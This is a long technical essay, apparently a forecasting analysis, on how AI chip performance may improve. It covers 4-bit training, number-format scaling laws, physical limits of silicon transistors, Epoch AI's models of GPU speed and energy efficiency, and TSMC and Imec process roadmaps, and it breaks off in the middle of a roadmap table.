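Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the estimate for GPT-4. So 4-bit training works at close to frontier scale. The 0.4% is less certain than the other figures, because Nvidia did not train a second model entirely in 16 bits for comparison. Instead, it copied the model at three points during training and continued each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. A copy already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits may not reach the loss of a model trained in 16 bits from the start.

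Making up even a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. By the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra would need roughly a third more compute to make up a 0.4% gap. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model would need about twice the compute to make up its 1.5% gap, which would cancel the speed advantage of 4 bits over 8 on a GB200. These estimates are rough, since the law comes from different models and data. The 12-billion-parameter model's test scores suffered less than its loss. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit version, although it did worse at programming (56.7% against 59.5%). Nvidia also found that switching to 16 bits near the end of training closes much of the gap in loss.

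None of the Nvidia models trained entirely in 4 bits. The company keeps about 15% of the layers in a longer format, along with attention (the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones) and the master copy of the weights. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests can mislead. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) adds that a fix for one model may not work for another.

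Keeping some of the work in higher precision reduces the speed gain from 4-bit arithmetic. Suppose 15% of the work stays in 16 bits on a GB200, where 16-bit arithmetic takes four times as long as 4-bit. If a run entirely in 4 bits takes 1 unit of time, this run takes 0.85 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.45 units, and a run entirely in 8 bits takes 2. The mixed run is therefore about 1.4× as fast as the 8-bit run, rather than twice as fast. If the 15% used 8 bits, it would be about 1.7× as fast.

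### Whether formats can shrink further

Shorter numbers make each operation cheaper, so a developer can afford a larger model or more data, but each parameter then holds less information. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured this trade-off in 465 small training runs. In their formula, a model with *N* parameters trained at *P* bits performs like one with

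*N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³

parameters, where γ is a constant fitted to the data. If cost is proportional to *P*, the best choice is 7 to 8 bits at any budget. Going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large for the same loss.

Better training methods soon lowered that optimum. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) put it between 4 and 8 bits, and *QuEST* (2025) put it at around 4. The QuEST method could train models stably even with 1-bit numbers, but using 4 bits was still slightly more efficient than using 3.

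The newest scaling law suggests that the optimal precision may rise again as compute budgets grow. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue that rounding causes some errors that neither more data nor more parameters can remove. In their simplest example, a weight's ideal value is 0.25, but the model can use only whole numbers. Training keeps pushing the underlying value back and forth across the rounding boundary, so the rounded weight cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0 forever instead of settling at 0. Such errors matter more in a large run, where the other sources of loss have shrunk. If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 16-bit, the optimum under this law is 8 bits throughout once the compute budget reaches about 5 × 10²² FLOP, in 16-bit equivalents.

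Nemotron 3 Ultra used at least 40 times that budget. Nvidia did not compare it with an 8-bit model trained on the same budget, so its success does not refute the law. But the law is based on models with fewer than a billion parameters, and other evidence points the opposite way. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training shrinks as compute grows, though some of it remains. A theoretical analysis, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), shows that low precision does not necessarily limit how far more compute can reduce the error, although it can make the error fall more slowly.

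Results below 4 bits have been much worse so far. *TernaryLM* (2026) trained a small model whose weights take only three values, equivalent to 1.58 bits. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was 58.4, compared with 28.3 for a 32-bit model. Its loss was therefore 22% higher, compared with about 1% higher in the 4-bit experiments.

Dally is more optimistic and expects number formats to use "quite a bit less than four bits". He points out that compression can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. That would help memory and communication more than arithmetic, since a chip has to unpack compressed numbers before multiplying them. He also promotes logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent. Multiplying two of them takes just an addition, and the largest rounding error at 4 bits is 9% instead of 13%.

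Number formats can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, and each halving would save less than the one before, even if accuracy were no obstacle. If every 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, which adds half a bit per number, going from 4 bits to 2 reduces storage from 4.5 bits per number to 2.5, a factor of 1.8. Going to 1 bit reduces it by a further factor of 1.7. The circuits that add up the products would still need to be wide. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* calls continued gains from shorter formats implausible. Past predictions of a minimum usable length have been too pessimistic, so one more useful halving is possible, but the halvings cannot continue for a decade.

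### Specialised chips

If number formats can't shrink any further, designers could still try to remove features that AI does not need. *Defying Moore* argues for this with a simulated chip called Galileo, which drops 64-bit arithmetic and the large register files of a GPU, among other things. In simulation, Galileo on a 12 nm process outperforms Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100.

Nvidia has built a physical example, a research chip that Dally presented in 2023. It does 95.6 trillion operations per joule, about ten times as many as the H100, but much of that advantage has little to do with specialisation. The research chip's figure is for 4-bit inference with half the inputs set to zero, while the H100's is for 8-bit work. The research chip also reaches that efficiency at its lowest voltage, 0.46 volts, and chips run slowest at their lowest voltage. Its clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760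 MHz, so matching its top speed at that voltage could take more than ten times as much silicon.

The most impressive gains from specialisation are measured against ordinary processors. In Dally's slides, an ARM processor uses 250 picojoules to carry out a 16-bit addition instruction, while the addition itself uses only 0.032 picojoules. A specialised chip can avoid nearly all of that waste, but so can a GPU with tensor cores. The price advantage of Google's TPUs comes partly from Nvidia's profit margin rather than from specialisation.

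The remaining energy goes to arithmetic and moving data. In an AI accelerator that Nvidia Research built, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, so efficiency would improve by less than a factor of two even if multiplication used no energy. Most of the rest went to moving numbers in and out of memory. Designers can reduce that by ordering the work so that each number moves less, which is probably the most promising use of further specialisation.

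A more radical option is to hardwire the steps of one kind of model into the circuit. Dally objects that models change too quickly. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used a more compact form of attention than the standard one, and a chip built around the standard form could not have taken full advantage of it. *Defying Moore* puts the time from detailed design to working chip at about 18 months, long enough for another such change. The NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) reports Dally's view that the best instructions are complex enough to save energy but general enough for almost any program. Matrix multiplication meets both conditions, and Nvidia has already built it into its chips. It would be hard to find another operation that is as common and as wasteful to run on present chips.

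### What remains without shorter formats

The earlier comparison of the P100 with the GB300, at 5.5 times the price, also gives an idea of how much progress depended on gains that are now running out. Performance per dollar rose as follows:

| What the comparison includes | Total gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter formats (16-bit on the P100, 4-bit on the GB300) | 134× | 72% |
| 16-bit operations on both chips | 21× | 41% |
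| 16-bit operations, without the gain from tensor cores | 4.3× | 18% |

The last row assumes that tensor cores made chips five times faster. This is the tenfold jump described earlier, divided by two to remove the gain from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

Chips that already had tensor cores improved at a similar rate. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 delivered 27% more bit-operations per dollar than the A100, and the GB200 delivered 1.9 times as many as the H100. Together, that is a 2.4-fold gain in about four and a half years, or 22% a year. Without the tenfold jump, the eighteen-year Nvidia series grew 24% a year, or about 27% after inflation.

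Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found faster growth without a change in number format, with operations per dollar for AI GPUs doubling every 2.1 years, or growing 39% a year. Epoch AI's recent data also show growth of about 40% a year at 8 bits, but that period includes the single large jump to Blackwell.

If format gains stop and nothing comparable to tensor cores replaces them, a reasonable central estimate is that performance per dollar will grow 20–25% a year. Over a decade, that would multiply it by six to nine, compared with 31 at the 41% rate and 54 at Epoch AI's 49%. A developer short of electricity would gain less, because some of the 20–25% came from higher power per chip. Manufacturing alone improved performance per watt by only about 10% a year.

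## What physics allows silicon chips

How long chips can keep improving, even at 20–25% a year, depends on how close silicon transistors are to their physical limits. Leakage, heat and supply voltage already constrain designers, and wires constrain them more with each generation. But chips still use tens of thousands of times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for computation. Two published models derive ceilings from such limits, one for a chip's speed and the other for its energy efficiency.

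### Leakage

Current flows through a transistor along a strip of silicon called the channel. The voltage on a terminal beside it, the gate, raises or lowers an energy barrier in the channel. When the transistor is off, the barrier is too high for most electrons to climb. But electrons behave partly as waves, so some pass straight through a thin barrier, an effect called quantum tunnelling. For a barrier of height *E* and width *L*, the share that gets through is roughly

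e^(−2*L*√(2*mE*)/ħ)

where *m* is the effective mass of an electron in silicon and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. With typical values (0.3 electronvolts and a fifth of a free electron's mass), making the barrier one nanometre thinner lets about 12 times as many electrons through.

A short channel also weakens the gate's control, because the voltage at the channel's far end pulls the barrier down. *Ab-initio-NEGF Fundamental Roadmap for Carbon-Nanotube and Two-Dimensional-Material MOSFETs* (Afzalian, 2025) found in quantum simulations that thin silicon sheets worked down to a gate length of about 11 nm at 0.6 volts. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026) puts silicon's limit near 10 nm and notes that transistors are already approaching it.

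In Afzalian's simulations, transistors made from sheets of other semiconductors only a few atoms thick reached gate lengths of 4 or 5 nm. They would count as a new device type, and real ones are far from ready. No published transistor has passed the test set by Trakarnvanich and colleagues, which requires matching silicon on at least three of five measures, such as current and consistency between devices, at a gate length below 10 nm.

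Density can keep rising for a while after gates reach their minimum length. On a 3 nm process, neighbouring gates are about 48 nm apart, and the gate itself takes up only part of that space.

Engineers have overcome one form of leakage before. According to Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, the insulating layer between gate and channel had shrunk to about 0.5 nm by the 22 nm process, and current leaked through it. Manufacturers switched to the FinFET, in which the gate wraps around a thin upright fin of silicon and controls it from several sides. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a paper on the standard technology for silicon logic, shows that an H100 would waste 520 watts if each of its 80 billion transistors leaked as much as the older flat type. With low-leakage FinFETs, it would waste about 0.01 watts.

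### The voltage floor

Lowering the voltage would still be the most effective way to save energy, but heat prevents designers from lowering it very far. At any temperature, some electrons have enough thermal energy to climb the barrier, and their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At room temperature, changing the current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts on the gate. Making the on-current 100,000 times the off-current therefore takes at least 0.3 volts. Short gates need more voltage. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) reports that a carbon-nanotube transistor with a 5 nm gate needed 73 millivolts for each tenfold change, partly because of tunnelling.

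In theory, a transistor can switch at a supply voltage of 36 millivolts. But the currents for "on" and "off" then differ only by a factor of four, and Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone could build complex logic that way. They cite studies of whole circuits that put the most efficient voltage at about 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits become so slow that the extra energy leaked during each operation outweighs the energy saved by lowering the voltage. Another estimate they cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, because a transistor also has to deliver enough current.

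Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Lowering that to 0.5 volts would halve the energy per switch, and lowering it to 0.2 would cut the energy twelvefold. But transistors slow down sharply at such voltages, so a developer would need much more silicon for the same computing speed. That could suit a developer who is short of electricity and can afford the extra chips.

Thermal noise also limits how small a transistor can be. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, and eventually random thermal fluctuations can switch it. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites an estimate that this happens at a gate length of 4–5 nm. Silicon would reach the leakage limit first.

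### Heat removal

An H100 gives off 700 watts from a die of 814 square millimetres, or about 86 watts per square centimetre. A chip that cannot shed its heat must run more slowly or leave some of its circuits idle. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. Markov cites projections that heat would soon force designers to keep 99% of a chip switched off.

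Better cooling has raised the limit since then. AMD says its MI455X, an AI chip launched in July 2026, relies on liquid cooling. But cooling doesn't reduce the electricity a chip uses, and stacked silicon is harder to cool. Two layers of logic produce twice the heat of one, and most of it has to leave through the same surface. Constantin describes a further problem with memory stacks. Hot memory loses its data sooner, so the chip has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat.

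### Wires

Shrinking improves transistors but slows the wires that connect them. A wire half as wide and half as tall has four times the resistance per unit of length, while its capacitance per unit of length hardly changes. Signal delay depends on the product of the two, so a signal takes about four times as long to cover the same distance. In very thin wires, electrons also scatter off the rough edges, which raises the resistance further. To reduce the delay, designers use thicker wires for long distances and insert amplifiers, called repeaters, along them. By 2014, repeaters made up 50–80% of the gates in high-performance chips, according to Markov.

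Wires also use energy, because each signal has to charge them. Their capacitance is about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho and colleagues found that it did not improve in industry roadmaps between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging one millimetre of wire takes about 0.1 picojoules. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and that fetching one bit from a memory chip takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as more than 500 operations.

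Transistors and wires each use up to about half of a chip's energy, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026). If wires used half and did not improve, even transistors that used no energy would only double the chip's efficiency. Short wires improve as transistors move closer together, but wires that cross the chip do not.

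### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Erasing means that two possible earlier states lead to the same later state, as when a circuit overwrites a 0 or a 1 with a 0. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.48 × 10²⁰ erasures, a figure that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also gives. This is not a limit on FLOP per joule, since each floating-point operation involves many bits.

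Ho and colleagues estimate that switching a logic gate in present chips takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 35,000 times this limit.

A working chip could not reach the Landauer limit of *kT* ln 2 per switch, because an energy barrier that low could not store anything reliably. The chance that heat flips a switch with a barrier of height *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), which is one half when *E* is *kT* ln 2. An H100's 80 billion transistors, at 1.83 billion clock ticks a second, have about 5 × 10²⁷ chances to fail in a year. To expect only one error a year, the barrier has to be about 64 *kT*, or roughly 90 times the Landauer limit. This simple estimate falls within the range that Ho and colleagues use, 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

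Reversible computing could avoid the Landauer limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, so it does not have to erase anything. It can also charge its wires and transistors gradually and recover most of the energy afterwards. If charging takes ten times as long, the circuit loses about a tenth as much energy. However, reversible circuits are slower, need more circuitry and require a very different design. Markov describes reversible superconducting circuits that used less energy than the Landauer limit near absolute zero, but they did not appear to scale. Reversible computing would count as a fundamental breakthrough here because it replaces conventional digital logic.

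Physicists have derived even more distant limits from quantum mechanics and the speed of light. Lloyd warns in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach them. According to Markov, they would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 years or more, so they don't help forecast the 2030s.

### A model of GPU speed

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), uses a limit on transistor size to estimate a limit on chip speed. The model draws on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It covers 32-bit speed (FP32) on a GPU's ordinary cores, the small units that do general calculations, and excludes tensor cores. The fitted formula is

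log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 log₁₀(number of cores) − 0.40 log₁₀(process size in nm)

Ten times as many cores make a chip about eight times as fast. Halving the process size with the same number of cores makes it 1.3 times as fast. A formula using both core count and process size accounts for 95% of the variation in speed between GPUs, but core count alone accounts for 94%. Smaller transistors therefore matter mainly because they let more cores fit on a chip.

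The model then extends both trends until they hit a limit. Process size stops shrinking somewhere between about 3 nm and 0.7 nm, which is slightly more than the diameter of a silicon atom. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors for each, down to a minimum of about 1.3 million per core. The median date is 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. Speed then levels off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

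Chips are already in that range. AMD's MI300X, from 2023, does 163 trillion 32-bit operations per second, according to AMD, and the MI455X does 315 trillion. Nvidia says its Rubin GPU, the AI chip in its Vera Rubin systems, does 130 trillion.

The formula itself has held up fairly well. The MI455X's speed and clock rate imply about 65,600 cores. With that many cores and a process size of 2 nm, the formula predicts 236 trillion operations per second, a quarter less than the chip's actual speed.

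The plateau is harder to test. A chip would have to be 3.2 times as fast as the MI455X to reach the top of the range, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At the model's pace, a doubling every 2.69 years, that would happen in early 2031. At the 1.67-year doubling time in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, it would happen in 2029. If chips pass 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and keep getting faster, the model's ceiling was too low.

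There are already several reasons to doubt this prediction. The most serious is that the model treats the names of process nodes as lengths. It takes its size limits from real dimensions, such as the width of a silicon fin, but applies them to the names. TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, is named for 1.4 nm, just below the model's median limit of 1.5 nm, but its gates will be several times longer. The predicted date of 2030 is therefore closer to when the names reach the limit than to when transistors stop shrinking. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge the problem but argue that names and real dimensions had shrunk together in the past.

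The model also leaves out tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI computation. Rubin is 31 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores as it is with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 270 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Rubin has two compute dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, so each die does 65 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That is about the same as the single die of the 2022 H100, but each Rubin die is about twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit work on tensor cores. Ordinary 32-bit speed can therefore stop rising well before chips reach physical limits, because designers use the transistors for something else.

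Stacking is also missing. The MI455X has eight compute dies on top of two larger dies that hold memory and connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. Moving the memory and connections to a lower layer leaves more room for arithmetic circuits above.

Price plays only a minor part in the model, and the article's figure for computation per dollar appears to be wrong. The article says that chips at the limit would deliver 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over three years. But a chip running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about that many operations in total over that period. Dividing by a price of several thousand dollars would make the result thousands of times lower.

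A second version of the model, fitted to typical GPUs instead of the fastest ones, gives a higher plateau of 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The same physics limits both kinds of GPU, so the difference must come from how the trends were extended, and the plateau is better read as a rough extrapolation than as a physical limit.

### A model of energy efficiency

The 2023 model by Ho and colleagues starts from physical quantities instead of past trends. It adds the energy that transistors and wires use in one operation:

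*E* = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

Here *Q* is the energy per transistor switch and *N* is the number of switches per operation. The second term assumes that each switch charges one wire of length *L* and capacitance per unit length *C* at voltage *V*. The model gives each quantity a range of values that future chips might achieve.

| Quantity | Range in the model | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J |
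| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | roughly 300 |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 to 2 pF | about 2 pF |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | about 240 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | about 0.7 V |

The minimum of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. About a tenth of them switch in a typical step. The maximum allows for the control circuits around the multiplier.

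Drawing random values from these ranges gives an average ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. 16-bit operations take about 16 times as much energy, so their ceiling is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. In a summary of the work, Ho and colleagues put the possible improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold.

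The result depends heavily on wires and voltage. The ceiling is only about 15 times the H100's efficiency if wire capacitance stays at its present value, wires shrink only to the 190 nm that an industry roadmap projects for 2037, and voltage stops falling at 0.5 volts. That figure still assumes that the other quantities reach the middle of their ranges. Much of the 207-fold improvement therefore requires better wires and lower voltages than the industry now expects.

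How long the headroom lasts depends on how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the long-run trend, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (2026) still uses the same figure. The table compares that 40% with the 10% a year that Dally attributes to manufacturing alone.

| Ceiling, relative to the H100 | Years to reach it at 40% a year | Years to reach it at 10% a year |
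|---|---|---|
| 15× | 8 | 28 |
| 50× | 12 | 41 |
| 207× | 16 | 56 |
| 1,000× | 21 | 72 |

If chips improve by 40% a year from the H100's launch in 2022, they would reach the 15-fold ceiling in about 2030 and the central estimate of the limit in about 2038.

The 40% trend seems to be holding with NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, but only for developers who can use the short number formats NVIDIA has concentrated on. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs that does 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule, including the energy for cooling and other equipment. If the GPUs use 60% of the site's power, they are about four times as efficient as the H100, an improvement of 42% a year. With 16-bit numbers, the same assumption gives only 17% a year. By the same estimate, Rubin is about 100-fold below the model's 8-bit ceiling, which leaves room for 14 more years of improvement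 at 40% a year.

A more pessimistic estimate of silicon's limits already looks doubtful. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation and concludes that further progress will need new devices. But NVIDIA's figures for the Rubin site work out to 71 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, including cooling. The proposed minimum is therefore not a general limit on silicon, though it might still apply to longer number formats.

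Neither the GPU model nor the energy model can be used to estimate what improvement will cost. The energy model also has no variable for time, so the years in the table come entirely from the assumed rates. A chip near its ceiling might run at such a low voltage, and so slowly, that nobody would buy it.

The energy model does, however, imply a limit on how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it at full power for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, a dollar would buy about 11 times as many operations. Any further gain would require better efficiency or cheaper electricity.

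### Why past limits failed

Engineers have passed many supposed limits. Optical theory seemed to prevent lasers with a wavelength of 193 nm from printing features much smaller than about 69 nm. Markov describes how manufacturers kept using these lasers down to the 14 nm process by distorting the patterns in advance to cancel out the blurring. Roadmaps from the early 2000s predicted that leakage would soon dominate power use, but Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 study that put its share below 2%.

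Forecasts have also been too optimistic. Industry estimates once predicted that 45 nm processors would reach 10 GHz, but they reached only 3–4 GHz. Markov advises examining the assumptions behind each limit. The limits that proved wrong assumed a particular design, such as a flat transistor or an undistorted pattern. The limit of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current and the Landauer limit follow from temperature and basic constants, so a new shape of silicon transistor will not remove them. The minimum process size in the 2022 GPU model is much less certain.

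A 2021 estimate by the online writer Veedrac is more optimistic than that model. According to Epoch AI's summary, transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers can stack silicon without losing too much space to wiring and power. Nvidia's 2020 chips had roughly 50 million transistors per square millimetre, so a 20-fold increase would bring density to about a billion. The H100 has 98 million, so reaching a billion would take about another tenfold increase.

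At a billion transistors per square millimetre, each would have a square only 32 nm wide. In the roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, gates are still 38 nm apart in 2037, and transistors need more room than that in the other direction. So even the lower end of Veedrac's range probably requires stacked transistors, such as the CFET.

Stacking adds transistors without making each one more efficient. If a chip had 20 times as many transistors in the same area, all as busy as today's, each would have to use a twentieth of the energy for the chip to give off the same heat. Efficiency would take nine years to improve that much at 40% a year, and 31 years at the 10% a year that comes from manufacturing alone.

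## What manufacturers plan for the 2030s

Physics allows silicon chips to improve further, but manufacturers still have to work out how to make better ones. Nvidia has announced AI chips up to 2028, and TSMC has announced process nodes up to 2029. Imec, a Belgian research centre where rival chipmakers and their toolmakers develop future technology together, has a roadmap that runs to about 2041. Up to 2029, the plans imply that better manufacturing will make a chip of fixed size and power only about 8% faster each year. After that, progress depends increasingly on devices that exist only in laboratories.

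### TSMC's schedule to 2029

TSMC's most advanced process in volume production is N2, which started in late 2025. The next full redesign is A14. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that trial production would start in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In April, TSMC (2026) announced two variants of A14 for 2029, called A13 and A12. The table gives the expected gains, mostly from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). N2P is a refined version of N2.

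| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 1.07–1.10× |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 1.02–1.03× |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.2× |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | n/a | n/a | 1.06× |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | higher | lower | higher |

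The density figure for A14 is for a typical chip, which TSMC assumes is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. Logic alone becomes 1.23 times as dense. A13 is A14 with every length reduced to 97%, so a circuit takes up 0.97², or 94%, of the area it does on A14.

Over the three years between N2 and A14, these gains average 6% a year in density and 10–13% a year in operations per joule. The efficiency gain is close to Dally's estimate that manufacturing improved performance per watt by about 10% a year over the previous decade.

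A designer cannot get the full gains in both speed and power, because raising the voltage for speed uses up the energy saved. If a designer moves a chip from N2 to A14 and keeps its area and total power the same, the chip has 1.2 times as many circuits, so each can use 83% as much power as before. At its old speed, each circuit would need only about 73%, which leaves some power for a faster clock. Interpolating between TSMC's two figures gives about 5% more speed. Performance therefore rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.05, or 1.26, which is 8% a year.

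Performance per dollar has recently grown 49% a year, or 20–25% a year without the gains from shorter number formats. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 8% a year would be about a fifth of the first rate and 35–42% of the second. These shares assume that an A14 wafer costs no more than an N2 wafer. It will probably cost more, which would make the shares smaller.

TSMC's processes for AI chips may do slightly better. TSMC now offers a new process for phones every year and one for AI and other heavy computing, such as A16 and A12, every two years. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2. If so, from N2 to A12, density would rise by 6–7% a year and energy efficiency by 12–16% a year.

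### Nanosheets and backside power

Two design changes account for much of this progress. The first is the nanosheet transistor, also called gate-all-around. It replaces the upright fin of a FinFET with a stack of thin horizontal sheets. The gate surrounds each sheet, whereas it touched the fin on only three sides. This gives the gate more control, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Designers can also make the sheets wider to carry more current or narrower to save power, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). N2 is TSMC's first nanosheet process, and A14 uses a second generation of the design.

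The other change is backside power delivery. In most chips, electricity enters from the top and passes through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors at the bottom. The power lines lose energy on the way and take up space that signal wires could use. To avoid this, a manufacturer bonds the finished wafer to a support, turns it over, grinds away most of the silicon and builds the power lines on the underside. A16 is essentially N2P with this change, so its figures in the table show roughly how much backside power improves a chip.

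Both improvements are scheduled, and Intel has used them in its 18A process since 2025. But manufacturers can gain from moving the power lines only once. Under Imec's roadmap, some signal wires also move to the back of the wafer from A14 onwards, which would extend the benefit for a while.

### How much is already decided

Wei said that developing a process such as A14, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. A process due to reach high volume in 2031 must therefore be in development by 2026, and one due in 2033 may be too. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A factory that TSMC approves at the end of 2026 would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

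New processes also tend to reach AI chips well after their introduction. Nvidia's Rubin, which arrived in 2026, uses a process from TSMC's 3 nm family, which ramped up in 2023. If the delay is again three years, A14 would reach AI chips in 2031 and A12 in 2032. The delay may be shorter this time, since TSMC is designing A16 and A12 for AI customers. Older processes also stay in use for years. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 33% of its wafer revenue from its 5 nm family, which dates from 2020, and only 3% from 2 nm.

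So the manufacturing gains for AI chips until about 2031 are mostly known. A new device type could not arrive in time to add much, and a sudden halt in improvement is also unlikely. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, reports that TSMC's A14 process is progressing faster than its N2 process did at the same stage. According to Wei, close to 90% of the 256-megabit memories on A14 test chips already work.

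### Finer printing

After 2029, TSMC will need a new way to print smaller features. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics collect. Current EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have an aperture of 0.33, so they can print features as small as about 13 nm. High-NA EUV machines use the same light with an aperture of 0.55, which reduces this to about 8 nm.

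Manufacturers can also print finer patterns on existing machines by exposing the same layer several times, though each exposure takes time and can add defects. TSMC has preferred this approach so far. Kevin Zhang, its deputy co-chief operating officer, said in April 2026 that none of its processes through 2029 would need High-NA, which he called very expensive. Intel plans to use High-NA for its 14A process in 2027 or 2028.

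In September, TSMC (2026) and ASML, the Dutch company that makes High-NA machines, announced that TSMC intends to use them in volume production from 2030. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names A10 or A11 as the most likely first process to use them. Imec says tests at its joint laboratory with ASML show that the technology can fully support A10.

High-NA machines can print only half the usual area in one exposure, which is a drawback for large AI chips. A lithography machine projects a reduced image of a mask, the plate that carries the pattern. Present machines shrink the pattern fourfold in both directions, but High-NA machines shrink it eightfold in one of them. With a mask of the usual size, this lowers the reticle limit from 858 to 429 square millimetres. A larger die needs two exposures that line up almost perfectly at the join.

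TSMC and ASML want to solve this with masks twice as long, and aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. High-NA itself is a scheduled improvement. The larger masks have target dates too, but they are closer to an undemonstrated improvement because suppliers still have to develop the equipment to make and use them. Until then, designers can divide a processor into smaller dies and join them in the package, as several already do.

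### Imec's roadmap to 2041

Imec's roadmap measures progress by the size of a standard cell, a small ready-made circuit that designers use to build logic. A cell's width is a multiple of the distance between neighbouring gates, and its height is the number of wires that fit across it times the distance between them. At N2, six wires at a spacing of 22 nm give a height of 132 nm. Multiplying the gate spacing by the cell height gives a basic unit of area, and logic density rises as that unit shrinks.

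The sizes and years below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038, CFET transistors become viable*. The last column is calculated from the sizes.

| Node | Year | Transistor | Gate spacing | Cell height | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | nanosheet | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
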